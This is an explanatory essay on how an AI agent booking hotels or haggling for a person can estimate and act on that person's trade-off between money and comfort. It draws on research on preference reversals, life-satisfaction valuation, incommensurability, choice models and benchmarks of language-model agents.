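One explanation is that she wants things besides her own happiness. Benjamin and his co-authors had the students compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped predict it. When the researchers asked about any choices that conflicted with the students' happiness forecasts, only 7 percent of the students called theirs a mistake, while 23 percent thought they would regret them. If this explanation is right, an agent that maximised the principal's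 happiness would leave out part of what she values.

Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2003) argue in *Lay Rationalism and Inconsistency between Predicted Experience and Decision* that people can be too "cold" when they choose, and concentrate on what looks like a sound reason, such as an economic value, a technical specification or a practical function. Their participants were more likely to favour the option that was better on such grounds when they made a decision than when they predicted their experience. In an earlier example from Hsee, most people said they would take a large, expensive chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small, cheap one shaped like a heart, although fewer than half expected to enjoy the cockroach more.

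Purpose and family could well explain why someone takes a demanding job, but they can't explain why someone chooses the cockroach. The closest hotel equivalent to that choice would be booking a room because its price has dropped from $400 to $240, when the principal would sleep just as well in a cheaper one. An agent has a fair case for questioning that booking. It has a weaker case for overruling a principal who takes a cheaper room to save for her daughter's education.

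The 83 percent figure also depends on how people are asked. Some Denver patients considered the same career choice at three different incomes. On average, 12 percent of them chose against their forecast at each income, but 22 percent did so at least once. Asking about only one income therefore misses some of these conflicts. All the choices were also hypothetical.

### Rates that depend on the question

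An agent might avoid forecasts of happiness and ask only about preferences. It would still have to decide how to ask, because two reasonable methods can rank the same two options differently. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), with pairs of bets like these:

- One offers a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
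- The other offers a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

When a safe bet and a risky bet are both worth about $3.95 on average, many people choose the safe one but put a higher price on the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. This preference reversal is hard to reconcile with any fixed value for each bet. The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the dollar amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists Grether and Plott (1979) tried to show that proper incentives would make it disappear, but failed.

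Reversals also occur without gambling. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes. One would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 casualties, while the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. About two thirds of the people who had to choose took the safer programme, in effect paying an extra $43 million to prevent 70 casualties, or about $614,000 each.

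Other participants saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled in a value that would make the two programmes equally good, a method called matching. A participant who answers that the safer programme would be as good as the other at $30 million should prefer the cheaper one when the safer one costs $55 million. Only about 4 percent of the matching answers implied a preference for the safer programme. Most participants who chose between the programmes therefore valued an avoided casualty at more than $614,000, while nearly all of those who did the matching task valued it at less.

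Tversky and his co-authors attribute this to people weighting attributes differently depending on the task. When choosing, people tend to pick the option that is better on the attribute they see as more important, whereas matching makes them consider how much of one attribute equals a given amount of another. The swing-weighting question that put a point of hotel satisfaction at $30 is a kind of matching. The principal's actual choices may therefore imply a higher figure if she sees comfort as more important than thrift, or a lower one if she sees thrift as more important.

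A person's exchange rate also depends on whether they are buying or selling. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs to half the students in a class and let the class trade. The typical owner would not sell for less than about $5.25, while the typical buyer would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75. Willingness to accept, the least a person would take to give something up, was therefore about twice willingness to pay.

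Ordinary economics predicts a gap, usually small, between what a person would pay to gain something and what they would accept to give it up, because a person who is paid ends up richer than one who pays. With the invented function V(w) = 20 ln w and $1,000 in hand, the principal would pay up to $95 for two extra points and would need at least $105 to give up two points. The usual explanation for a larger gap, that losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases, is disputed. Plott and Zeiler (2005) found that the gap for mugs could vanish when participants had practiced the pricing procedure and answered anonymously.

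The room an agent treats as the default can decide which room the principal gets. Suppose room B is two satisfaction points better than room A and costs between $40 and $90 more. The principal sincerely says she would pay up to $40 to move from A to B, but would want at least $90 back to move from B to A. An agent that treats A as the default would value a point at $20 and should leave her in A, while one that treats B as the default would value a point at $45 and should leave her in B.

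Even a neutral table of hotels may influence a person's exchange rate. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people usually choose with the options side by side but then experience only one, and that the value of an attribute can differ systematically between the two situations. The gap between an 8 and a 9 is obvious in a list but may be much less obvious to a guest in room B who never sees room C.

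Shafir (2003), in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, argues that inconsistent preferences come from fundamental features of how people process information, not from carelessness or avoidable error. He therefore rejects the view that the inconsistencies are noise around a true rate, which better questions could reduce. If he is right, asking the same question more often will give the agent a more precise answer to that question without revealing a rate that holds for other questions.

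### Rates from life-satisfaction surveys

Economists can value public projects using people's reported life satisfaction, without asking them about trade-offs. They estimate how much a change, such as less loneliness, and extra income each raise life satisfaction, then calculate how much income would have the same effect as the change. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that this method gives higher values than people's real choices would. If money matters less for people's well-being than for their choices, it takes more money to match a given gain in well-being.

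According to *Measuring life satisfaction*, by the housing charity HACT, UK Treasury guidance sets a standard value of £13,000 for a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10, with a low value of £10,000 and a high value of £16,000. *Wellbeing discussion paper* (MacLennan and Stead, 2021), a background paper marked as not being government policy, explains these figures, which are in 2019 prices.

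The low value comes from health policy. British officials already use a money value for a quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life in full health. The discussion paper values such a year at about £70,000 and treats it as equal to about seven points of life satisfaction, which gives £10,000 per point. It says there is some uncertainty about which levels of the 0–10 scale should mark the ends of that seven-point range. According to the paper, the high value comes from research on what people would pay for changes in life satisfaction, whereas HACT traces it to cautious estimates of the effect of income. The central value is halfway between the two.

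Another method, which gives a very different answer, assumes that life satisfaction equals a constant plus b times the natural logarithm of income, plus other influences. At an income of Y pounds, each extra pound raises satisfaction by about b/Y points, so a point is worth about Y/b pounds. If someone's income is £28,000, a point is worth £80,000 when b is 0.35 and about £14,000 when b is 1.96. MacLennan and Stead report published or forthcoming estimates of b across that range, and describe 0.35 to 0.50 as the values considered most robust for the long-run effect of income.

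They nevertheless recommend £13,000, mainly because it fits the values departments already use. With b at 0.35, one point for one year would be worth more than a life year. This objection is sensible for a government that has to compare spending on hospitals with spending on railways, but it means the official figure reflects a decision to be consistent as well as a measurement of people's preferences.

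The logarithm also reproduces the gap between what people would pay and what they would accept, on a much larger scale. With b at 0.35, the same person would give up at most £26,400 of her £28,000 to gain a full point, because she cannot pay more than she has, but she would need about £460,000 to make up for losing one. The Treasury's figure avoids this because it is linear, so a point has the same value whether someone gains or loses it, and whether she is rich or poor.

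That makes the figure a poor choice for a proxy agent, whose principal's wealth is a legitimate reason to book a different room. The units also differ. The Treasury's £13,000 is the value of one point of life satisfaction for a year, or about £36 for a day, whereas hotel B's two-point lead over hotel A is in a score for the room. If the better room raised the principal's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for a day, which is only a guess, the Treasury's rate would value that at about £7. The method is more useful for decisions that could change her life satisfaction for months, such as whether to rent a flat with a long commute.

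### Trade-offs that may have no rate

Every method so far has produced a number, but people sometimes refuse to give one. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) studies "taboo trade-offs", which set something people hold sacred against something ordinary, usually money. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for a boy or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for long, even when he decided to save the boy. They thought better of him for deliberating for long when he had to choose between two boys.

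These reactions show that people condemn even thinking about certain exchanges, but not that the two sides cannot be compared. Someone outraged by the administrator's hesitation may believe that the boy's life is worth far more than $1 million of equipment. Hospitals also make such decisions all the time but describe them differently, for example as setting a budget for transplants.

The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), gives the refusal a deeper justification. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month, yet some of them would accept a job that involved the same absence. Raz thinks this is coherent because being a spouse or a friend partly consists in not putting a price on the other person's company, so someone willing to name a price would have a different kind of relationship.

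Ruth Chang replies in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability* (2001) that a comparison better explains the indignation. On her view, a friend is so obviously worth more than cash that the offer is an insult. If so, the agent needs only a very low λ for friendship, not a special category. But people do skip a friend's party to save the fare, and they don't seem to think they have made a terrible bargain.

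The main argument that some options have no rate does not rely on outrage. It is known as the small-improvement argument, and both Raz and Chang discuss it. Suppose the principal could fly to her sister's birthday for $600 or stay at home and keep the money. She knows what both would be like and does not find either better. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Going for $600 is not better than staying at home, and staying at home is not better than going for $600.
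2. Going for $580 is better than going for $600, because it is the same trip for less money.
3. Going for $580 is still not better than staying at home. A $20 discount does not settle the matter.
4. If going for $600 and staying at home were exactly as good as each other, anything better than going for $600 would also be better than staying at home. By step 2, going for $580 would then be better than staying at home, which contradicts step 3.
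5. So the two are not exactly equal, and neither is better than the other.

A combined utility cannot represent this because it gives each option one number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the argument is sound, the formula fails for such choices no matter how well the agent measures λ.

Raz concludes that options like these are incomparable. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), agrees that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but thinks they can be related in a fourth way, which she calls "on a par". Adapted to the birthday, her reasoning is that a $5 flight would clearly be better than staying at home, so the two can be compared at that price. Adding one dollar to the fare should never make them incomparable, so they must still be comparable at $600. Critics object that the same reasoning would prove that a man who loses one hair at a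 time never goes bald.

### Vague, unformed or revealed after all

The weak point of the argument is step 3. The principal may have a rate but not know it precisely. If she can only judge the value of the visit to within $200, a $20 discount will not change her answer, even if there is a correct answer that more thought or a conversation with her sister might reveal. This explanation seems right for many purchases, especially unfamiliar ones. It is less convincing when she knows everything relevant. In Chang's example, a person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, finds neither better, and would still not prefer the tea if it were slightly more fragrant. It is hard to see what she doesn't know about her own taste.

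John Broome, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), suggests instead that "better than" may be vague in the way that "bald" is. A fare of $100 is definitely worth paying and a fare of $3,000 definitely is not, but for a range of fares in between, the question has no definite answer. On this reading, it is wrong to say that neither option is better, because that too would be a definite answer.

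Both readings lead to similar mathematics. The agent keeps a range of acceptable values for λ instead of a single value, and it treats one option as better only if that option scores higher at every value in the range. In the birthday example, the range is wide enough that a $20 discount leaves the two options unranked.

Many economists would reply that the principal will eventually either buy the ticket or not, and that her choice will reveal a rate whatever she says. Anyone who chooses the $55 million road programme has valued avoiding a casualty at $614,000 or more, even if she insists that lives have no price. Refusing to name a rate therefore does not avoid the trade-off. But a single choice gives only an upper or a lower limit on the rate, and it may not reveal even that if she could just as easily have done the opposite. The experiments of Tversky and his colleagues also suggest that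 different tasks would reveal limits that contradict each other.

A stronger reason for insisting on a rate is that a person without one can be led to lose money for nothing. Suppose the principal holds a refundable ticket that cost $580. She does not think going is better than staying home with the refund, so she is willing to return the ticket. Later, she does not think staying home is better than paying $600 to go, so she is willing to buy a new one. She ends up on the same flight and $20 poorer, though no single step went against her preferences. An agent that trades often and considers each decision separately could repeatedly lose her money this way.

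The agent can avoid the loss without inventing a rate if it keeps a record of the options it has given up and refuses any that are clearly worse than one of those. After returning the $580 ticket, it would not buy the same flight for $600 unless something else had changed.

### What the agent should do with the disagreement

Suppose the agent has three estimates of what a point of satisfaction is worth to its principal: $40 from her past bookings, $70 from a matching question, and $120 from her forecasts of her own well-being. All three rule out hotel A, but the choice between B and C depends on which estimate the agent uses. What the agent should do next depends on why the estimates differ.

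If the principal has one stable rate and each method measures it with some error, the agent should combine the estimates. A simple average is about $77, so it books B, and a further question is worth asking only if the answer could plausibly push the figure past $100. (How to weigh inconsistent evidence of this kind is a problem in its own right.)

If the methods measure different things, their average has no clear meaning. Her bookings are evidence of what she would choose, while her forecasts are about how she would feel. A proxy agent should use the bookings and the matching answer, and take B. An agent told to make her trip as happy as possible has a reason to take C, although Benjamin's results suggest it might neglect other things she cares about.

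If Shafir is right and the question partly creates the preference, the agent cannot be neutral, because it has to present the choice in some form. It can at least make its questions resemble the real decision, and ask both what she would pay to move up from B and what saving would persuade her to move down from C. If she picks B both times, her preference is stable enough to act on. If her answers conflict, telling her so is honest but may make her less satisfied. Wells and Iyengar (2005), in *Positive illusions of preference consistency*, tested the idea that people stay satisfied partly by wrongly believing that their preferences are consistent.

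If the principal hasn't yet formed a preference, the agent should give her time and information. It could book B with free cancellation, describe what the extra $100 would buy, and let her change her mind. If her preference is merely vague, the agent may choose a figure within the range, say $80, since she has no definite preference that rules it out. Keeping to that figure protects her from the kind of loss in the ticket example.

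If B and C are incomparable or on a par, asking the principal more questions won't reveal the missing exchange rate. The agent can still discard A and then choose between B and C by a rule she has accepted, such as taking the cheaper one. It should not tell her that B scored higher, because that score would depend on a number the agent made up. When more is at stake than a night's sleep, as with her sister's birthday, the agent should let her decide.

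An agent should handle taboo trade-offs differently, because just asking about them can do harm. If it asks a woman how much money she would take to miss her father's funeral, it offends her whatever it does with the answer. It should assume she is going and look for the cheapest acceptable way to get her there. If every flight costs more than she has authorised it to spend, it should give her the fares and ask what she wants to do, without suggesting what the funeral might be worth.

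## Learning the trade-off from choices, ratings and questions

An agent starting work for a new principal doesn't know λ, her exchange rate between money and satisfaction. It can estimate λ from her past bookings, her ratings of the places she stayed, or her answers to questions. All of this evidence is noisy, so the agent needs a model of how someone with a given exchange rate behaves when she doesn't always follow it.

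### Estimating a rate from choices

Suppose, for illustration, that the new principal has often chosen between rooms like A and B, and between rooms like B and C. She took B over A 80 percent of the time and C over B 30 percent of the time. Someone who followed a fixed λ exactly would pick the same room from each pair every time. The usual way to allow for inconsistency is the logistic choice model:

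P(B over A) = σ(β[(S_B − S_A) − λ(p_B − p_A)]).

The square brackets contain B's lead over A in combined utility. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns that lead into the probability that she picks B. A lead of zero gives one half, and a large lead gives nearly 1. β measures how consistently she chooses. If β is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the room with the higher combined utility.

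To find λ and β, the agent converts each percentage into log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which undoes σ. The log-odds are 1.39 for 80 percent and −0.85 for 30 percent. B offers two more points than A for $50, and C offers one more point than B for $100, so

β(2 − 50λ) = 1.39 and β(1 − 100λ) = −0.85.

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second leaves 3β = 3.62, so β is about 1.2. Putting that back into either equation gives a λ of about 0.017. A point is worth about $59 to her, and the agent should book B.

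One pair of rooms is not enough to find both the dollar value of a point and β. The 80 percent figure fits both a principal who values a point at $100 and chooses rather erratically (β = 0.92) and one who values a point at $33 and chooses carefully (β = 2.8). On the other pair, the first would take C over B half the time and the second almost never would. The third pair can then be used to check the model. With the fitted values, she should take C over A about 63 percent of the time. If she does so only 40 percent of the time, the model is wrong about her in some way, and more bookings of the same kind will not fix it.

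The estimate is also less precise than it looks. If the percentages come from 20 choices for each pair, the standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about $41 to $104 per point, which barely overlaps the rates at which the agent should book C.

The calculation assumes that the agent knows the satisfaction scores. If C is only half a point better than B for this principal, the same bookings imply about $76 a point, and if it is a point and a half better, about $48. Her own ratings can help, because they show how much she likes each kind of room. But the agent can't infer λ from ratings alone, since a guest who gives C a 9 has not shown what she would pay for it. The agent also gets ratings only for rooms she chose, which she presumably expected to like, and hotels can manipulate the scores.

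The agent doesn't need scores for two rooms if it sees her choose between them at several prices. If she takes room B half the time when it costs $118 more than room A, B is worth about $118 more to her than A. Market researchers extend this to separate features, such as breakfast or a sea view. They estimate weights for how strongly each feature and the price affect people's choices, then divide a feature's weight by the price's weight to get people's willingness to pay for it. The agent still needs scores of some kind for rooms that have nothing in common with those she has seen.

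In longer lists, duplicate listings can distort the model's predictions. With all three hotels listed, the model predicts that she chooses B 60 percent of the time, C 26 percent and A 15 percent. If the website lists C twice under different names, B's predicted share falls to 47 percent and C's combined share rises to 41 percent, although she has no new room to choose from. An agent that learns from search results should therefore merge duplicates first.

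### Separating preferences from mistakes

The model treats every departure from the better room as a random slip, but she could also book B 80 percent of the time by choosing consistently. Her employer may pay for four trips in five, and she may book B on every work trip and A on every trip she pays for herself. A single rate fitted to all her bookings would then describe neither kind of trip. The agent can discover this if it knows who paid.

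Systematic mistakes are harder to find because they look like preferences. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that many combinations of preferences and errors produce exactly the same behaviour, and that choosing the simplest combination does not reliably pick out the right one.

In the choice model, for example, reversing the signs of both β and the combined utility leaves every probability unchanged. The same bookings therefore fit a principal who likes comfort and low prices and usually gets them, or one who likes bad, expensive rooms and usually fails to book them. They also fit a principal who makes no errors and wanted exactly what she booked each time, including the rooms she complained about. We reject the last two accounts because of what we know about people in general, since her bookings alone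 can't rule them out.

More realistic cases are harder to settle. Suppose she takes C at $240 only when the website shows it marked down from $400. The label clearly affects her choice, but the agent cannot tell from her bookings whether she enjoys the bargain or the label misleads her. It has to add an assumption, such as that a choice she stands by after an explanation counts for more than one she made quickly. Choosing that assumption is partly a judgement about which of her choices deserve respect, and the developers should make it openly or ask her to make it.

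### Learning weights from strangers' judgements

An agent without any record of its principal could start from weights that suit people in general. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, estimated such weights for agents built on large language models (LLMs), which haggled over goods such as cameras, bicycles and wine. MERIT is their score for how well an agent has done for the buyer. It is a weighted sum of three terms:

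- **Consumer surplus** is (limit − deal price) / (limit − seller's cost), where the limit is the most the buyer would pay.
- **Negotiation power** is (asking price − deal price) / (asking price − seller's cost).
- **Acquisition ratio** measures how similar the item bought is to the item wanted. A text model converts each item into a list of numbers, and the ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 when the buyer gets exactly what she wanted.

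To find the weights, Oh and colleagues recruited 180 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and excluded those who failed an attention check. Each person read 20 pairs of negotiations between LLM agents and judged which negotiation in each pair had gone better for the buyer. In half of the pairs, both buyers got the item they wanted, and in the rest, the two negotiations ended with different items.

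The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the hotel choice model but uses the differences in the three terms. After rescaling to sum to 3, the weights were 1.01 for consumer surplus, 0.88 for negotiation power and 1.10 for the acquisition ratio. (The rescaling discards β, so the published weights do not show how consistently the raters judged.)

MERIT matched the judgements better than the buyer's profit did, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.68. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The comparison favours MERIT somewhat, because the researchers fitted its weights to these judgements and describe no separate test set. That advantage is probably small, though, because there are only three weights and up to 3,600 pairs.

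More seriously, two of the three terms measure price. For any one item, the limit, asking price and cost are fixed, so both terms fall in a straight line as the deal price rises. An agent can therefore learn how much weight each term deserves only from comparisons between items, however many judgements it collects about one item at different prices.

The weight of 1.10 also doesn't mean that raters cared most about getting the right item. Every alternative on offer scores at least 0.56 for similarity, so getting the wrong one lowers the score by at most 0.48 points. In one camera market, the seller's cost is $400, the asking price is $550 and the buyer's limit is $500, and moving the price from the limit down to the cost changes the score by 1.6 points. The same problem of ranges arose when the hotel agent gave price and comfort equal weights.

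MERIT also implies an exchange rate, but it depends on the seller's margin, which should not matter to the buyer. In that camera market, each dollar off the price adds 0.016 points. A film camera scores 0.57 for similarity to the digital single-lens reflex (DSLR) camera that the buyer wants, and so loses 0.47 points. If both cameras had the same cost, asking price and limit, about $29 off would make up for getting the film camera. If the seller's cost were $300, it would take about $55 off, even though the buyer's opinion of film cameras would be the same.

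The similarity score is a stand-in measure from a text model that has no information about individual buyers. For a buyer who wants a flagship smartphone, a budget phone scores 0.77 and a gaming phone 0.74, so MERIT treats the budget phone as the better substitute, though many buyers would disagree.

The raters were also judging deals in which they would neither pay for the camera nor use it, and the instructions told them which item the buyer was eager to have. Their answers show what strangers regard as a good deal for a buyer, but not what any particular buyer would give up for the camera she wants. They may still be a useful default for a haggling tool.

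The score can still improve bargaining. When Oh and colleagues put the formula in GPT-5.1's instructions, its average price for a single item fell from about $279 to $270, and it still reached a deal 99 percent of the time. But MERIT gives a failed negotiation a score of zero, which builds in an assumption about how badly the buyer needs the item. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the buyer, a rigid schedule of rising offers had a higher average score than the MERIT instructions (1.86 versus 1.78), although it reached a deal only 67 percent of the time. A principal who needs a camera for a wedding on Saturday would probably prefer the agent with the MERIT instructions, because it reached a deal more often.

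### Booking before the rate is known

Sometimes the agent has to book while it is still unsure of λ. Suppose it thinks that a point is equally likely to be worth $200 (λ = 0.005) or $20 (λ = 0.05) to the principal. It could calculate each hotel's combined utility at both rates and take the average, either in satisfaction points, using S − λp, or in dollars, using S/λ − p.

| Hotel | Points if λ = 0.005 | Points if λ = 0.05 | Average in points | Average in dollars |
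|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.55 | 1.50 | 3.53 | $570 |
| B | 7.30 | 1.00 | **4.15** | $740 |
| C | 7.80 | −3.00 | 2.40 | **$750** |

The agent books B if it averages in points and C if it averages in dollars. For any known λ, the two units rank the hotels the same way, because converting between them multiplies every score by the same number. But here, converting points to dollars multiplies the first column by 200 and the second by 20, so the dollar average gives ten times as much relative weight to the possibility that she values comfort highly.

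To choose a unit for averaging, the agent has to decide what stays the same across the two possibilities, which depends on why it is unsure. If it doesn't know whether she is rich or poor, the uncertainty is about V, the value of her remaining money. An extra point of comfort is then equally good for her either way, but a dollar matters more if she is poor, so it makes sense to average in points. If the agent knows her finances but not how much she cares about hotel rooms, the uncertainty is about S. A dollar then has the same value to her either way, so averaging in dollars makes more sense.

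Often the agent will be unsure about both, and neither unit will be quite right. Choosing the room with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the shortfall from the best room for her actual rate, doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on the unit. B is safer in points, where it could fall short by at most 0.5 and C by 4.5, but C is safer in dollars, where it could fall short by at most $90 and B by $100. Rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1 selects B, but adding a terrible fourth hotel could then change the result, as the $840 room did earlier.

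The agent is in effect choosing one room for two possible principals, so the difficulty resembles comparing the welfare of two people. Developers should at least know which comparison their software makes. A program that averages its estimates in "dollars per point" will spend more of the principal's money than one that averages them in "points per dollar", and the programmer may have picked one without noticing.

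### When a question is worth asking

The agent could also ask her before it books. If it learns that λ is 0.005, it books C, worth 7.8 points, and if λ is 0.05, it books A, worth 1.5 points. The average is 4.65, which is 0.5 more than the 4.15 it expects from booking B without asking. So the agent should ask only if the time and irritation to her amount to no more than half a point. The same calculation in dollars gives a limit of $45.

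The question is worth nothing if no answer would change the booking, for example if her only possible rates are $30 and $90 a point. But if she travels twenty times a year and her rate stays the same, a perfectly accurate answer is worth up to ten points over the year.

Real answers are less reliable, and small errors can remove most of the benefit. Suppose her answer indicates the right rate four times in five. If it indicates $200 a point, the agent should still book B, because C would be a bad mistake if the answer were wrong. If it indicates $20, the agent books A, which is only slightly better than B on average. The question now gains her 0.025 points instead of 0.5. Since people's stated rates can change with the wording of the question, an agent that assumes perfect answers will ask far too often.

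The choice of question also matters. With β at 1.2, asking her to choose between A and C is worth 0.42 points, while asking her to choose between B and C is worth only 0.15. At $200 a point, she only slightly prefers C to B and would often pick B anyway, so the agent would learn little from her answer. Her preference between A and C is much stronger, whichever rate is hers.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) applies this reasoning to whole interviews. A POMDP is a standard mathematical model for acting in stages without seeing everything that matters. The program keeps a probability for each utility function that the user might have. At each step it either asks another question, which takes time and effort, or stops and makes a decision. Planning several steps ahead is useful because a question that is worth nothing by itself may be valuable if a second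 one follows.

*Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) applies a similar idea to agents that question their users while bargaining for them. An agent that waits until it has seen some offers can avoid asking about deals the other side would never accept. For example, if a landlord will not lower the rent, the tenant's agent only needs to ask her what she would give up for a better moving date.

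In these methods, the principal only answers, but *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) lets her plan too. It models a person and a robot who both aim to maximise the person's reward function, which only the person knows. Researchers now often call this an assistance game. The robot has a reason to watch and ask, and the person has a reason to teach the robot, even if that means acting differently from how she would alone.

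In the hotel case, a principal who books B shows the agent that a point is worth between $25 and $100 to her. If she expects the agent to book her hotels for years, she could add that she would take C at $220 but not at $240. The agent then knows that a point is worth between $80 and $100, which will help it choose among hotels it has not seen yet.

This works only if she knows her own rate, and the experiments on preference reversals suggest that she may not. The agent must also interpret her actions correctly. If it mistakes a lesson for an ordinary booking, or the reverse, it will become confident in the wrong rate. The limit Armstrong and Mindermann identified applies here too, because the agent still needs some assumption about how her behaviour relates to what she wants.

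### How well current agents discover preferences

Language-model agents rarely carry out such calculations explicitly. They receive a request and decide, sentence by sentence, whether to ask something or act. *ACCORD* (2026) tests how well this works in online shopping and travel booking, with 100 scenarios for each. A language model, GPT-5.1, plays the user and follows rules about when to reveal four kinds of preference:

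- She reveals a firm preference, such as a shoe size, only if the agent asks about it.
- She has some flexible preferences, and is partly satisfied if the agent fails to meet them.
- She may want something unavailable, and names a fallback once the agent tells her so.
- She may form a new preference only when the agent mentions a feature that she had not considered.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models, met every preference in about 26 percent of the shopping tasks and 21 percent of the travel tasks with ordinary instructions. Its average scores for each kind of preference, out of 1, show where it had trouble.

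| Preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, revealed if asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unavailable, with a fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed after the agent mentions a feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences are less impressive than they look, since an unmet one still scores between 0.3 and 0.7 in the travel test. The low score for newly formed preferences in shopping matters more for learning λ, because a principal cannot put a price on free cancellation if she has never thought of wanting it. A general question about her needs will not reveal that value, so the agent has to show her an option that includes free cancellation.

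Most of the models asked the user little. In the shopping tasks they completed, GPT-4.1 typically sent the user one message and DeepSeek-V3.2 sent none. A second set of instructions required the agent to declare, before each step, whether it had an uncertainty to raise with the user, but this did not help consistently. Claude's rate of perfect shopping results rose from 25.7 to 29.1 percent, but with only 100 scenarios a difference of that size could easily be chance. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 70B, asked so many questions that its completion rate on the travel tasks fell from 95.7 to 22.5 percent.

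A plausible reason is that the instructions made agents look for uncertainty without making them estimate how useful an answer would be. An agent can be very unsure about something that would not affect the booking. The test gives agents little reason to distinguish useful questions from useless ones, because asking carries no penalty until the agent reaches the limit of 20 messages.

*ACCORD* also treats money more simply than a proxy agent should. The user has price limits, such as a hotel under $300 a night, or under $400 if necessary. A booking either meets the limit or doesn't, and the agent gets no extra credit for finding an equally good room at $200. The test therefore measures whether agents find out what a user wants, but not whether they learn how much it is worth to her in dollars. The users are simulated and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents with real customers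 may do better or worse.

### The rates that language models assume

An agent that doesn't ask the user and has no record to learn from still makes choices, and those choices imply a rate of exchange between money and satisfaction. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) measured this rate by having three language models choose hotel rooms for a user. Each model chose between 240 pairs of rooms that differed in price and six features. The researchers fitted a logistic choice model to the answers, calculated the willingness to pay for each feature, and compared the results with an earlier study of human preferences for rooms at a Hong Kong hotel. The figures are in Hong Kong dollars, with nearly eight to the US dollar.

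| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 18 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 721 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 68 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 12 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 378 | 122 |

All three models would pay much more than people for the club and for free cancellation, and less for the view. This may be partly because the club's description was long and mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. When the researchers removed those details, Llama's figure for the club fell from 1,874 to 864. Some of that drop is reasonable, because a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that may not. But a hotel could try to exploit this sensitivity by describing its extras at length.

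A short description of the user had a much larger effect. When the researchers told the models that the user was on a business trip and that the company was paying and wanted the stay to be comfortable, the implied value of club access rose to between HK$9,700 and HK$14,200, although the most expensive room cost only HK$3,200. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the weight on price, so it becomes very large when a model almost ignores the price. The models had in effect set λ close to zero, which is an understandable reading of the instruction, but most finance departments would object to it.

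When acting for a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheapest room every time. That makes it impossible to estimate a rate, because any sufficiently high λ fits the choices equally well. The student might gladly pay HK$50 for free cancellation, but prices differed in steps of HK$400, so the experiment could not show whether Gemini would pay that for them. An agent told "as cheap as possible" should find out whether the user means it literally.

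Showing the models three earlier choices of the cheaper room brought their figures closest to the human ones. Reusens and colleagues regard this as better alignment, but the human figures are averages over many guests. A user who always takes the cheaper room probably values extras less than the average guest does, so a model that had learned her preferences should produce figures below the average. The examples may only have corrected the models' general tendency to overspend.

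Other researchers have asked language models directly how much people would pay. In the *Journal of Marketing Analytics*, Sebastian Oetzel and Tobias Maiberger compared the answers of simulated and real customers for four products, according to *AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds* (Nordqvist, 2026). The human participants named the highest price they would pay, and a randomly drawn price could then decide whether they bought the product. This gives people a reason to be honest, because a false figure cannot lower the price and may make them buy something they don't want or miss something they do. The researchers then gave GPT models the participants' characteristics and asked for comparable valuations.

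For a chocolate product, the simulated average was about 86 percent too high. For a glass bottle, it was only about 3 percent too high, but the answers had a different spread, which led to different pricing decisions. The models undervalued earplugs. They overvalued the two products that people buy mainly for pleasure, but Nordqvist notes that the model version also varied between products, so the study cannot isolate the cause. The pattern may therefore not mean that an agent would overspend on comfort.

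A proxy agent has even more reason than a shop to worry about how much valuations vary between people. If half of all travellers value a hotel point at $20 and half at $200, a model that correctly gives the average of $110 would lead the agent to book C for everyone. Half of them would be better off in A, and no comparison of averages would reveal the error.

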